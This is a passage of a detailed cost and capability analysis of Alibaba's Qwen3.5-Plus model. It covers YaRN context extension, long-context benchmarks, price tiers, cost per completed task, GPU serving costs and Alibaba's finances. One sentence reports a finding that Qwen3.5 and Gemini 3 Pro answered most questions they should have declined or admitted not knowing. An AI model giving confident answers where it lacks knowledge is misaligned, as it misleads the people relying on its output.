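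1. Divide the desired length by the native length to get the scale factor, s. Qwen's example uses 4, which allows for 1,048,576 tokens.
2. Leave the fast pairs unchanged, because the model needs them to tell the order of nearby tokens.
3. Slow the slowest pairs by the factor s. With a factor of 4, these pairs have the same angle at position 1,000,000 as they previously had at position 250,000.
4. Slow the pairs in between by a smaller amount.
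5. Multiply the queries and keys by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, which sharpens the model's focus on the most relevant tokens. For a factor of 4, this is about 1.14 each, so the attention scores rise by about 30%.

For Llama models, Peng and colleagues suggest leaving a pair unchanged if it makes more than 32 turns within the native window and slowing it by the full factor if it makes less than one. In Qwen3.5, those thresholds would leave 15 pairs unchanged and slow ten by the full factor and seven by part of it.

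YaRN changes only the 15 attention layers. The 45 DeltaNet layers don't use rotary positions, but they have to fit four times as much text into a state of the same size.

### The effect on short requests

Qwen warns that YaRN may make the model worse at shorter texts. The main open-source serving programs use a fixed scale factor, so the slow pairs stay slowed even when a request has only 5,000 tokens. Qwen therefore advises users to turn on YaRN only when they need it and to choose the smallest suitable factor, such as 2 for texts of about 524,288 tokens.

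Peng and colleagues describe an alternative, dynamic scaling, which recalculates the factor as the text grows:

s = max(1, current length ÷ native length)

A request within the native window then has a factor of 1 and loses nothing. But every change in the factor also changes the rotation of all earlier keys, so the server has to store the keys unrotated in its KV cache and rotate them when needed.

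Qwen does not say how much a fixed YaRN factor reduces quality. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports some evidence from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Training it with a longer window, with or without YaRN, gave about the same results on command-line tasks as turning YaRN on only for the test. The standard window did slightly better than all three. But the paper partly attributes this to the poor quality of the longest training examples, so it is weak evidence against YaRN itself.

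### Whether the hosted service uses YaRN

Alibaba has not said how Qwen3.5-Plus reaches one million tokens. Neither Alibaba Cloud's launch post nor the Junyang Lin message that Willison quoted names a method.

Alibaba most likely used YaRN to give the hosted model its one-million-token window. Qwen recommends YaRN for the same model, and the team had already used it to extend Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B from 256K to one million tokens, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Alibaba could also have trained the hosted model on longer texts, as Nvidia did with the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

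The method matters even to customers who never send a long request, because if Alibaba applies a fixed scaling factor to every request, short ones could get slightly worse answers from Qwen3.5-Plus than from the downloadable model. Dynamic scaling, or separate servers for long requests, would avoid that. Alibaba's published test scores are for the downloadable model, so they don't show whether Qwen3.5-Plus answers short requests equally well.

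### The price of a nearly full request

At launch, a request with 900,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens cost $1.12 on the international service and $0.53 in mainland China. Input made up 97% of each bill. Alibaba later cut the international price, which reduced the cost of this request to $0.47, so it is now cheaper on the international service than in mainland China.

Splitting the material into parts can bring each request into a lower price tier. Suppose the model writes 5,000 tokens of notes on each part, and a final request turns all the notes into a 5,000-token answer. The table includes the cost of that final request.

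| Price list | One request | Four parts of 225,000 tokens | Eight parts of 112,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, at launch | $1.12 | $0.43 | $0.48 |
| International, since the price cut | $0.47 | $0.43 | $0.48 |
| Mainland China | $0.53 | $0.30 | $0.14 |

On the international service, splitting the material into four parts saved 62% at launch but now saves only 8%. Splitting it into eight costs slightly more than sending one request, because the extra notes cost more than the lower tier saves. Splitting it into eight still saves 74% in mainland China, and now also in Virginia and Frankfurt, where the Beijing prices now apply.

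When a customer has several questions about the same material, caching can make it affordable to keep the material whole. In Beijing, ten questions with 5,000-token answers about the same 900,000 tokens cost 37.2 yuan without caching and about 8.9 yuan with it, if the pauses between questions stay under five minutes. Repeating the eight-part method ten times costs 9.7 yuan without caching and would cost about 4 yuan with it.

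### What splitting loses

A model that processes a document one part at a time can't directly connect facts in different parts. For example, a definition near the start of a contract may change the meaning of a clause 600 pages later. If the two are in separate requests, the model can connect them only if its notes include both, and it may leave out a detail whose importance depends on another part.

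Counting is also harder, because the notes may list the same event twice under different descriptions. Software poses a similar problem, since a bug may involve two files that ended up in different parts.

Other tasks are easy to split into separate requests. A customer who wants every date in a collection of letters, or a summary of each chapter of a book, loses little by sending the letters or chapters separately. The parts also fit within the model's native window, and the server can process them in parallel.

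### How well the model uses long input

Alibaba published two long-context scores for the open model, 68.7 on AA-LCR and 63.2 on LongBench v2. AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require analysis across several documents. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about long documents, conversations, code and tables. Random guessing would score about 25.

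On AA-LCR, Qwen3.5 tied with Qwen3-Max-Thinking for the lowest score of the six models in Alibaba's table. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 74.0. On LongBench v2, Qwen3.5 came third, behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

These scores provide little evidence about performance near one million tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both tests and put their combined input at about 145 million tokens, or 240,000 per question on average. The texts in LongBench v2 range from 8,000 to two million words, so some don't fit even in the extended window. Alibaba doesn't explain how it handled those texts, or whether it used YaRN.

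Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Qwen3.5-Plus itself near one million tokens. The closest is the main experiment in *ATLAS*, by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University. They tested 26 models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at lengths from 8K to 1M tokens. The table gives that model's scores out of 100 with thinking on.

| Type of test | Lengths up to 128K | Lengths up to 1M |
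|---|---|---|
| Finding facts, combining them and reasoning in steps | 85.3 | 55.9 |
| Practical tasks, such as answering questions and understanding code | 64.7 | 45.1 |
| AA-LCR and LongBench v2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Overall | 71.0 | 54.4 |

The overall score understates the decline because AA-LCR and LongBench v2 use fixed texts, so their scores are the same in both columns. The right-hand column also averages over all lengths from 8K up. From 128K to 1M alone, the first row averages about 52, compared with 85 at shorter lengths. The same calculation gives about 76 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score at lengths up to 1M.

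Qwen3.5's overall score fell by 23%, close to the average of 24% for all the models, and it dropped from ninth place to tenth. Thinking mode raised the overall score by eight points at lengths up to 128K, but by only four when the test included lengths up to 1M.

It is unclear how much of the decline comes from the extended window. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they ran Qwen3.5 with YaRN, through a hosted service or with its native window. They removed the middle of any text that exceeded a model's advertised window, so if they used the native window, the model never saw most of the longest texts, and Qwen3.5-Plus might do better. But Qwen3.6-Plus, a newer hosted model from Alibaba, scored 55.0 on the same scale, hardly more than Qwen3.5.

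Across all the models, performance at greater lengths dropped most on finding particular passages and answering questions from documents, and least on understanding code. In the Qwen team's own test of YaRN, Qwen3-VL did much better, with 99.5% accuracy at one million tokens, but it only had to find one distinctive frame in a video and answer a question about it.

Harder questions can hurt a model's performance well before its window is full. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 and eight other model configurations, mostly with 128K tokens of input and on some tasks with up to 365K. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but all did much worse as the questions became harder. The test limited output to 16K tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

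## What a finished task costs

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. The cheaper model may write more reasoning, take more steps or fail more often, and the customer pays for all of it. A fair comparison uses the cost per task, which is the total bill for completing one task correctly.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt by the success rate:

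cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

The token counts cover every call in an attempt, including the reasoning. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 40% of the time, a correct result takes 2.5 attempts on average and costs $0.25. A model that costs twice as much per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.22 per correct result. If a model never succeeds, its cost per task is infinite.

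### What the formula assumes

The formula treats attempts as independent, so a second try has the same chance of success as the first. That is reasonable for repeated tries at one problem, but it can mislead when the success rate is an average over many problems. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. All eight models solved the same 230 bugs and failed on the same 100. A customer with one of those 100 bugs could pay for many more attempts and still have no fix, even from a model with a high average score.

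The formula also assumes that checking whether a result is correct costs nothing. This is nearly true when a program can test the result, but a person's time may cost far more than the tokens. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, and another costs $0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time. Their token costs per success are $0.25 and $0.83. If checking each attempt takes $2 of someone's time, the total costs per success become $5.25 and $4.17, so the second model is cheaper.

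Checking the output matters for both Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis found that both models gave an answer 88% of the time when they should have declined or admitted that they didn't know.

### How reasoning can reverse a price ranking

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of the 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price had the higher total bill. In a revised version from May 2026, which used 12 sets of tasks, some of them for agents, the share rose to 32%.

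Chen and colleagues give the example of a lottery problem that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved correctly. The two answers were about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost about 2.5 times as much for that problem, although its output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning, the number of such reversals fell by 70%.

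The largest reversal found was 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku appears to have answered without extended reasoning, so that number partly reflects a difference in settings.

The study didn't include a Qwen model, but two of its results are relevant to the price comparisons with Google. Gemini 3 Flash costs a quarter as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro for short prompts, but it used more than twice as many reasoning tokens. Its total cost was $643, or 55% of Pro's $1,169. On one set of general knowledge questions, Flash cost almost twice as much as Pro. A Google customer might therefore save much less by switching to Flash than the price list suggests.

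Kimi K2.5 used about 92 million reasoning tokens, almost exactly as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its bill was about a quarter of Pro's, in line with the difference in price. Price reversals are common but not the usual outcome, especially when the price gap is large.

In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analyzed cost separately from quality, so their results show the cost of attempts, not of correct answers. Customers can often change how much a model reasons. If a request omits the setting, the model uses its own default, and Qwen3.5-Plus reasons by default.

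Reasoning usually makes up most of what a customer pays for output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports a median share of 94.7% across test runs with reasoning turned on. The share is lower when a task needs a long answer. Using fewer tokens doesn't always make a model cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro but cost 12% more to test, because Google had raised the price per token.

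### Why more steps cost so much

Input makes up most of the cost of running an agent. Bai and colleagues found this was true for fixing software bugs, even with caching, because the history an agent resends grows with every step.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 3,000 tokens at each step. It sends 970,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 3.14 million over 40, more than three times as many. Without caching, the input would cost $0.39 for the shorter run and $1.26 for the longer one on Alibaba's international service. In Beijing, the last three requests of the longer run would also cross the 128,000-token threshold, above which the price per token is 2.5 times as high.

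A model that needs more steps can therefore lose a price advantage faster than the number of steps suggests. Caching reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the agent runs that *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) analyzes, text reused from the cache made up 80–99% of the input. For one expensive model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, storing text in the cache still accounted for 74% of the cost.

Failed attempts are often more expensive than successful ones. In the study of software bugs, the models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens per unsolved problem, and Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably recognize an unsolvable task, so they keep searching and rereading files.

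Spending more didn't reliably improve results. When an agent tried the same problem four times, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. The most expensive runs involved more repeated views and edits of the same files. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, an older Alibaba model, about half of all file actions were repeats. That may not be true of Qwen3.5, which Bai and colleagues didn't test.

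Costs are also hard to predict. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the difference could reach 30-fold. When asked to predict their own token use, the models underestimated it. Predictions based on a trial run are more accurate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one 11-cent run on a new coding task was enough to predict the cost of other wordings and reasoning settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run.

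### When the same text takes a different number of tokens

The same document can cost different amounts to process on two models with the same price per token, because their vocabularies can split it into different numbers of tokens. Alibaba claims that Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary improves "efficiency" by 10–60% over the Qwen3 series, but doesn't define the term. If it means that each token covers 10–60% more text, a document that took 1,000 tokens on the older models takes between 625 and 909 on Qwen3.5, a reduction of 9–38%. If it means 10–60% fewer tokens, the document takes between 400 and 900.

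On the more cautious reading, a price per token 60% below Qwen3-Max's works out to 64–75% less for the same text. The saving applies to questions, reasoning and answers. A long document can also fall into a lower price tier. For example, 140,000 old tokens could become about 127,000 new ones, just under Beijing's first threshold. Alibaba claims the gain only for "most languages", so customers would need to measure it on their own text to be sure.

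Alibaba compared its vocabulary only with its own earlier one, so none of this helps in a comparison with Google. *Switchcraft* (2026), however, independently compares the input token counts reported for different models on the same requests to use software tools. The count for Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model in the series, was about twice that for OpenAI's GPT models, while the count for Kimi K2.5 was about the same as for GPT.

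*Switchcraft* attributes the difference to the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. But services also convert tool descriptions into text in different ways, which may explain part of it. The result might not apply to ordinary documents. If Qwen3.5-Plus did need twice as many input tokens as Gemini 3 Pro, its input would cost two-fifths as much instead of one-fifth, at launch prices on the international service.

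### Independent measurements of Qwen3.5

Artificial Analysis counts the tokens models use on a fixed set of tests, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), published the day after the launch, reports that the downloadable model scored 45 and used about 86 million output tokens, 80 million of them for reasoning. Kimi K2.5 used 89 million and GLM-5 used 110 million, so Qwen3.5's token use was not unusually high for a model of its kind. But it used 37% more than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 29.

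Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gives the same total of 86 million for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 40. The total for Gemini 3 Pro works out at about 56 million, based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). The next table multiplies these counts by each model's lowest output price when Qwen3.5 launched.

| Model | Output tokens | Output cost, international | Output cost, mainland China |
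|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 86 million | $206 | $59 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 86 million | $516 | $123 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 million | $672 | |

These figures are estimates for Qwen3.5-Plus, because Artificial Analysis tested the downloadable model through a separate Alibaba Cloud service that cost 50% more per token. They also leave out the cost of input tokens. The full test cost about $820 for Gemini 3 Pro, of which output made up roughly four-fifths.

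Qwen3.5-Plus used as many tokens as Qwen3-Max, so it kept its full price advantage. Its output cost 60% less on the international service, and it scored five points higher. The saving would be larger if some of Qwen3-Max's requests exceeded 32,000 input tokens, because its price doubled above that length. The two models were tested about three weeks apart, but Kimi K2.5 has the same score and token count in both reports, so the test probably hadn't changed.

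Qwen3.5 used about 54% more output tokens than Gemini 3 Pro, which reduced its price advantage, but it was still much cheaper. On the international service, its price per output token was 20% of Gemini 3 Pro's, and the extra tokens raised its total output cost to 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's. At Beijing rates, they raised the ratio from about one-seventeenth to about one-eleventh.

Later versions of the index measure the average cost per task. Artificial Analysis calculated $0.36 per task for Qwen3.5 on version 4.1.1 and $0.47 on version 4.3.2. The price per token stayed the same, but the tests changed. Both figures are costs per attempted task, because Artificial Analysis doesn't divide them by a success rate.

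Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* shows how much a price advantage can shrink on the newer tests.

| | Qwen3.5 with reasoning | Claude Opus 5, low effort | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $3.60 | $25 | $25 |
| Output tokens for the full test | 95 million | 26 million | 140 million |
| Cost per attempted task | $0.47 | $1.10 | $5.86 |
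| Index score | 18 | 39 | 51 |

At low effort, Opus 5 cost about seven times as much per output token as Qwen3.5 but only 2.3 times as much per task, and it scored more than twice as high. Dividing the cost per task by the index score gives 2.6 cents per point for Qwen3.5 and 2.8 cents for Opus 5, but this comparison is rough because an index score isn't a success rate. Raising Opus 5's reasoning setting from low to maximum effort increased its cost per task more than fivefold.

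Qwen3.5-Plus would cost less per task than the downloadable model. The same tokens would cost about $0.31 per task at its lowest international price and about $0.09 at Beijing rates. Caching could reduce both figures. The full test cost $941 for Qwen3.5, and output accounts for only $342 of that, so the rest must be mostly input. Artificial Analysis lists a cached-input price for Opus 5 but not for Qwen3.5, which suggests that Qwen3.5's bill included no caching discount.

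### Adding the success rate

Alibaba's launch scores allow a rough estimate of cost per success on two agent tests, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 38.3 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| MCP-Mark | 46.1 | 53.9 | 33.5 |

At the launch-day international price, Qwen3.5-Plus would cost 19% as much per success as Gemini 3 Pro on Tool Decathlon and 23% as much on MCP-Mark, if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt. Both figures are close to the 20% price ratio, so the difference in success rates has little effect on the comparison.

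Success rates matter much more in the comparison with Qwen3-Max. If an attempt on Qwen3.5-Plus costs 60% less, a success costs 80% less on Tool Decathlon and 71% less on MCP-Mark. "60% cheaper" may therefore understate the saving for agent work. However, these figures are based on Alibaba's own scores, and Alibaba Cloud didn't publish how many tokens each model used to reach them.

### How many extra tokens would remove the advantage over Gemini 3 Pro

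A request with 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, including reasoning, costs $0.088 on Gemini 3 Pro at Google's prices. The table shows how many tokens Qwen3.5-Plus could write for the same total price, assuming equal input.

| Qwen3.5-Plus service | Cost with 4,000 output tokens | Output tokens for equal cost | Compared with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | $0.0176 | 33,300 | 8.3 times |
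| Global, at launch | $0.0176 | 33,300 | 8.3 times |
| Global, since the price cut | $0.0051 | 124,600 | 31 times |
| Mainland China | $0.0051 | 124,600 | 31 times |

For the international service, the calculation is:

(0.088 − 20,000 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (2.40 ÷ 1,000,000) = 33,333

At Beijing rates, a single request with a short answer cannot reach the point of equal cost, because Alibaba limits reasoning to 81,920 tokens. On the international service, that point is 33,300 output tokens, and it would fall to 30,000 if Qwen3.5-Plus counted the same input as 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

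The margin is smaller for an agent that takes extra steps, because both input and output grow. If they grow in proportion and the requests stay short, Qwen3.5-Plus can use five times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro before it costs as much on the international service, or 17 times as many at Beijing rates. With the success rates from MCP-Mark, those limits fall to 4.3 and 15 times. For requests of more than 256,000 tokens at launch prices, the limits were 2.5 to 3.3 times on the international service and five to seven times in Beijing, assuming equal success rates.

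Qwen3.5 used 1.5 times as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index, well below all of these limits. An individual task could still cost more on Qwen3.5-Plus, particularly a long one on the international service, but the model very probably cost less than Gemini 3 Pro for most work that both could do. Price gaps this large often outweigh differences in token use. In *Science Prediction Universe*, the cheapest setup used 2.6 times as many input tokens as OpenAI's Astra at medium effort and cost about 2% as much.

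### Alibaba's later figures for cost per task

By November 2026, Alibaba itself was advertising cost per task. When it released Qwen4-Max, it reported that the average cost of a task on Work360, its own benchmark, had fallen 58%, from RMB 26.58 with Qwen3.8-Max to RMB 11.16, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba attributes the reduction to lower prices and fewer tokens.

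The two effects multiply. A 40% price cut and a 30% reduction in tokens, for example, would together lower the cost by 58%, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A customer whose tasks don't use fewer tokens on the new model would get only the price cut.

Work360 reflects a customer's actual bill better than a price per token does, but Alibaba chose the tasks. The average cost is also hard to interpret without a success rate, since a model can use fewer tokens by giving up sooner. Other companies now advertise this way too. On the day it covered Qwen4-Max, TechNode also reported that Tencent's Hy4 flash had cut the cost of AI tasks by 95% in internal tests.

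## Whether the price covers the cost of serving

Alibaba has not published what it spends to serve Qwen3.5-Plus, so outsiders have to estimate this cost from tests of the open model. Even the lowest Beijing price would cover the cost several times over on recent Nvidia GPUs if the hardware stayed busy, but it might not cover the cost on the older H200.

### Estimating the serving cost

Unlike the list price, the serving cost is what the provider itself spends to process tokens:

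cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

SemiAnalysis measures throughput in InferenceX, a series of tests that it repeats as hardware and software change. As it explains in *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5*, it runs the model on real hardware and varies the number of simultaneous requests. It then compares GPUs at the same output speed per user, because any GPU looks cheaper when its users accept slower output.

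SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B200* covers tests up to August 2026, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. With the weights compressed to four bits, one Nvidia B200 processed 12,503 tokens per second while each user received 50 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 costs the largest cloud companies $1.73 per hour:

12,503 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 45.0 million tokens per hour

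$1.73 ÷ 45.0 = $0.038 per million tokens

This result averages input and output tokens, so the right comparison is Alibaba's average price for the same mix, eight input tokens for every output token. In the lowest tier, at launch-day dollar prices, that is:

Beijing: (8 × $0.115 + $0.688) ÷ 9 = $0.179

International: (8 × $0.40 + $2.40) ÷ 9 = $0.622

The next table adds results from SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B300* and, for the H200, its *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*. The last three columns are in dollars per million tokens, counting input and output tokens together.

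| GPU and hourly cost | Input / output per request | Bits per weight | Output speed per user | Serving cost | Beijing price | International price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, $1.73 | 8K / 1K | 4 | 50 tokens/s | $0.038 | $0.179 | $0.622 |
| B300, $2.26 | 8K / 1K | 4 | 50 tokens/s | $0.040 | $0.179 | $0.622 |
| H200, $1.22 | 8K / 1K | 8 | 83 tokens/s | $0.234 | $0.179 | $0.622 |
| H200, $1.22 | 1K / 1K | 8 | 43 tokens/s | $0.541 | $0.402 | $1.40 |

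The international price is well above the serving cost in every row. The Beijing price is more than four times the serving cost on the newer GPUs but about three-quarters of the serving cost on the H200.

Slower replies could lower the H200's cost. In the test with 8,000 input tokens, it handled only about 16 requests at once. The cost fell from $0.297 to $0.234 when the speed per user dropped from 118 tokens per second to 83. If it kept falling at that rate, the H200 would break even at the Beijing price at roughly 50 tokens per second. Faster replies also cost more on the B200, where 200 tokens per second for each user raises the cost to $0.11.

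SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison* puts the H200's cost on agent workloads at only $0.017 per million tokens at 78 tokens per second. This is probably because of caching, which also lowers what Alibaba charges. If 95% of an agent's tokens were reused, 4% were newly stored and 1% were output, a Beijing customer would pay an average of 0.164 yuan per million, or about $0.024, which is still above the H200's cost but only by about $0.007.

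All these estimates assume fully used hardware, exclude the cost of training the model, and use hardware that may differ from Alibaba's. According to Momentum Asia's *Alibaba Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, were already running at scale in Model Studio. Wu said Chinese chips still lag behind foreign ones in performance, but Alibaba gets better value by designing its chips, cloud and models together. SemiAnalysis ranks only Nvidia and AMD GPUs for Qwen3.5, so its figures are a rough guide to Alibaba's costs in Beijing.

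### When running the model yourself is cheaper

A customer can avoid Alibaba's price by running the open model, which mainly requires memory. Its 397 billion parameters take up 794 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 397 gigabytes at eight bits. At 807 gigabytes, the download is slightly larger than the 16-bit figure, which fits the count of 403.4 billion parameters in overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026).

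Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, says the full model needs at least one Nvidia HGX B200 server, which has eight GPUs and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Qwen also publishes an eight-bit version, which would fit on half of that server.

At SemiAnalysis' retail rate of $2.60 per GPU-hour, the server costs $20.80 an hour, or about $500 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. At the B200 throughput above, it could process about 360 million tokens an hour. The table shows how the cost per token varies with the share of that capacity the customer uses.

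| Share of capacity used | Cost per million tokens | Compared with Beijing, Virginia or Frankfurt | Compared with Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.058 | 68% cheaper | 91% cheaper |
| 50% | $0.116 | 35% cheaper | 81% cheaper |
| 20% | $0.289 | 62% more expensive | 54% cheaper |
| 10% | $0.578 | 3.2 times the price | 7% cheaper |
| 5% | $1.16 | 6.5 times the price | 86% more expensive |

Renting the server is cheaper than paying the Singapore price once the customer uses more than about 9% of its capacity, or 87,000 of these requests a day. Compared with the Virginia price, renting is cheaper only above 32%, or about 303,000 requests a day. A company whose staff use the model only during a 40-hour week can't reach 32%, because those hours are 24% of the week.

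Renting by the hour and switching the server off at night would cut the cost, but servers were often unavailable in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand rental capacity had sold out. A customer on a one-year contract pays for the nights as well, and the price of such a contract for an Nvidia H100, the model before the H200, had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

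Older hardware weakens the case for self-hosting. At the H200's cost of $0.234, even a server in constant use would be more expensive than the Virginia service. It would break even with the Singapore service at 38% of capacity, assuming the hourly cost of a very large cloud company, which most customers can't match.

These comparisons favor self-hosting in some ways. They leave out the cost of the engineers who keep the server running, and they assume four-bit weights, which can make a model's answers slightly worse. Using Alibaba's cache would also make running an agent through the API cost far less than the full price.

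Alibaba can share the same hardware among many customers who are busy at different times, so it should be able to use more of its capacity than a single customer could. At $1.73 an hour, a fully equipped B200 operator would need to use only 21% of capacity to cover its hardware costs at the Beijing price.

### What other hosts charge

The open model's license allows anyone to sell access to it, so other hosts' prices offer another clue to the serving cost. In October and November 2026, overfeed.news recorded these prices for the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many hosts through one account. The last two columns use the same mix of eight input tokens to one output token.

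| Price from | Input | Output | Average price | Compared with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | $0.50 | $3.60 | $0.84 | 4.7 times |
| 21 October | $0.39 | $2.34 | $0.61 | 3.4 times |
| 23 October | $0.50 | $3.60 | $0.84 | 4.7 times |
| 10 November | $0.60 | $3.60 | $0.93 | 5.2 times |
| 17 November | $0.45 | $3.00 | $0.73 | 4.1 times |
| 27 November | $0.50 | $3.60 | $0.84 | 4.7 times |

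These averages range from 2% below Alibaba's Singapore price for Qwen3.5-Plus to 50% above it. overfeed.news attributes the changes to Qwen, but OpenRouter could also have switched which host's price it displayed.

At least two of the prices look like Alibaba's own. The highest, $0.60 and $3.60, is what Alibaba Cloud charged internationally for the open model when Artificial Analysis tested it. The lowest, $0.39 and $2.34, is exactly 35% less. In June, Price Per Token's *Qwen3.5 Plus API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed Qwen3.5-Plus at $0.26 and $1.56, also exactly 35% below Alibaba's Singapore price. The match suggests Alibaba was offering the same discount on both models. If so, the lowest price on OpenRouter is not evidence of other companies' costs.

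The remaining prices are slightly below Alibaba's international price for the open model, which is where competing hosts would be expected to set them. They sell to the same customers and only have to undercut Alibaba a little to attract those who want this model. Alibaba's Virginia service is much cheaper, but its computing may take place in mainland China, which some customers can't accept.

None of this proves that Alibaba sells below cost in Beijing. The hosts' prices are more than ten times the estimated cost of a fully used B200 at retail rates, but their servers may be older or often idle, and they also need to make a profit. The prices also don't follow hardware costs closely. The output price rose by 54% between 21 and 23 October, and no host's hardware costs change that much in two days. The prices do show that companies selling the same model outside China either saw no need to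 match the Beijing rate or could not afford to.

### Why the mainland price is so low

Competition for users is the best-supported explanation for the low mainland price, although low costs may be why Alibaba can afford it. Spare capacity and the chance to sell other cloud services could also be reasons.

Chinese cloud companies had spent years cutting prices to win market share, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). Alibaba also has a reason besides revenue to want more users. In March 2026, Wu told investors that more users and more varied work produce data that Alibaba can use to improve its models, which then attract more users. A low price in China would fit that plan, but Wu didn't say that Alibaba had set any price below cost to carry it out.

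The evidence on costs comes mainly from Alibaba's statements to investors. Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August 2026 earnings call, quotes Wu as saying that AI products have "significantly higher gross margins" than the cloud business on average. Chief financial officer Toby Xu said servers with AI chips usually pay for themselves within three years and last five. If the money comes in evenly, such a server brings in at least 1.67 times its cost over its life. Alibaba also said on the call that its own models and other companies' models earn similar gross margins.

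The cloud division's margin on adjusted EBITA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and amortization, rose from 11.6% in the June quarter to 14.5% in the September quarter, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). This measure deducts server depreciation, so the division as a whole is covering the cost of its hardware.

These figures are too broad to show whether one model's price covers its cost, though. In August, Alibaba's model and application services were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of just over 16 billion yuan, or about 4 billion a quarter. The cloud division took in 61 billion yuan in the September quarter and made a profit of 8.8 billion, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba could lose money on Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing without any visible effect on the division's results.

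The division's profit also excludes the cost of developing the models. In the June quarter, Alibaba combined its cloud business with T-Head in one reporting segment and put its model labs, the consumer Qwen business and the workplace product QwenWork in another. The second segment lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. According to 饶, Alibaba attributes the increase in this loss partly to the cost of running the Qwen app. The loss is the clearest sign of a subsidy in the company's accounts, but the subsidy goes to the consumer app and model development, so it doesn't show that Alibaba subsidizes businesses that pay by the token.

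Spare capacity is a weaker explanation because Alibaba's managers have consistently described a shortage, not the idle servers that would make any price above the cost of electricity worth accepting. In March, Wu expected AI computing to stay scarce for three to five years, especially in China. According to MarketBeat, he also said that month that token use on Model Studio had grown sixfold in three months. In August, he said that demand would continue to exceed supply.

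According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that Alibaba Cloud was moving scarce computing resources toward services that charge by the token. That shift would make little sense if those services lost money on every request, unless Alibaba cared more about winning users than about profit.

Even at Beijing rates, a fully used B200 would bring in about $8 an hour from selling tokens, compared with $2.60 from renting it out at the retail rate. An H200 running at 83 tokens per second for each user would bring in only $0.93 an hour, less than its hourly cost. Whether the Beijing price makes good use of scarce hardware therefore depends on which hardware Alibaba uses to serve the model.

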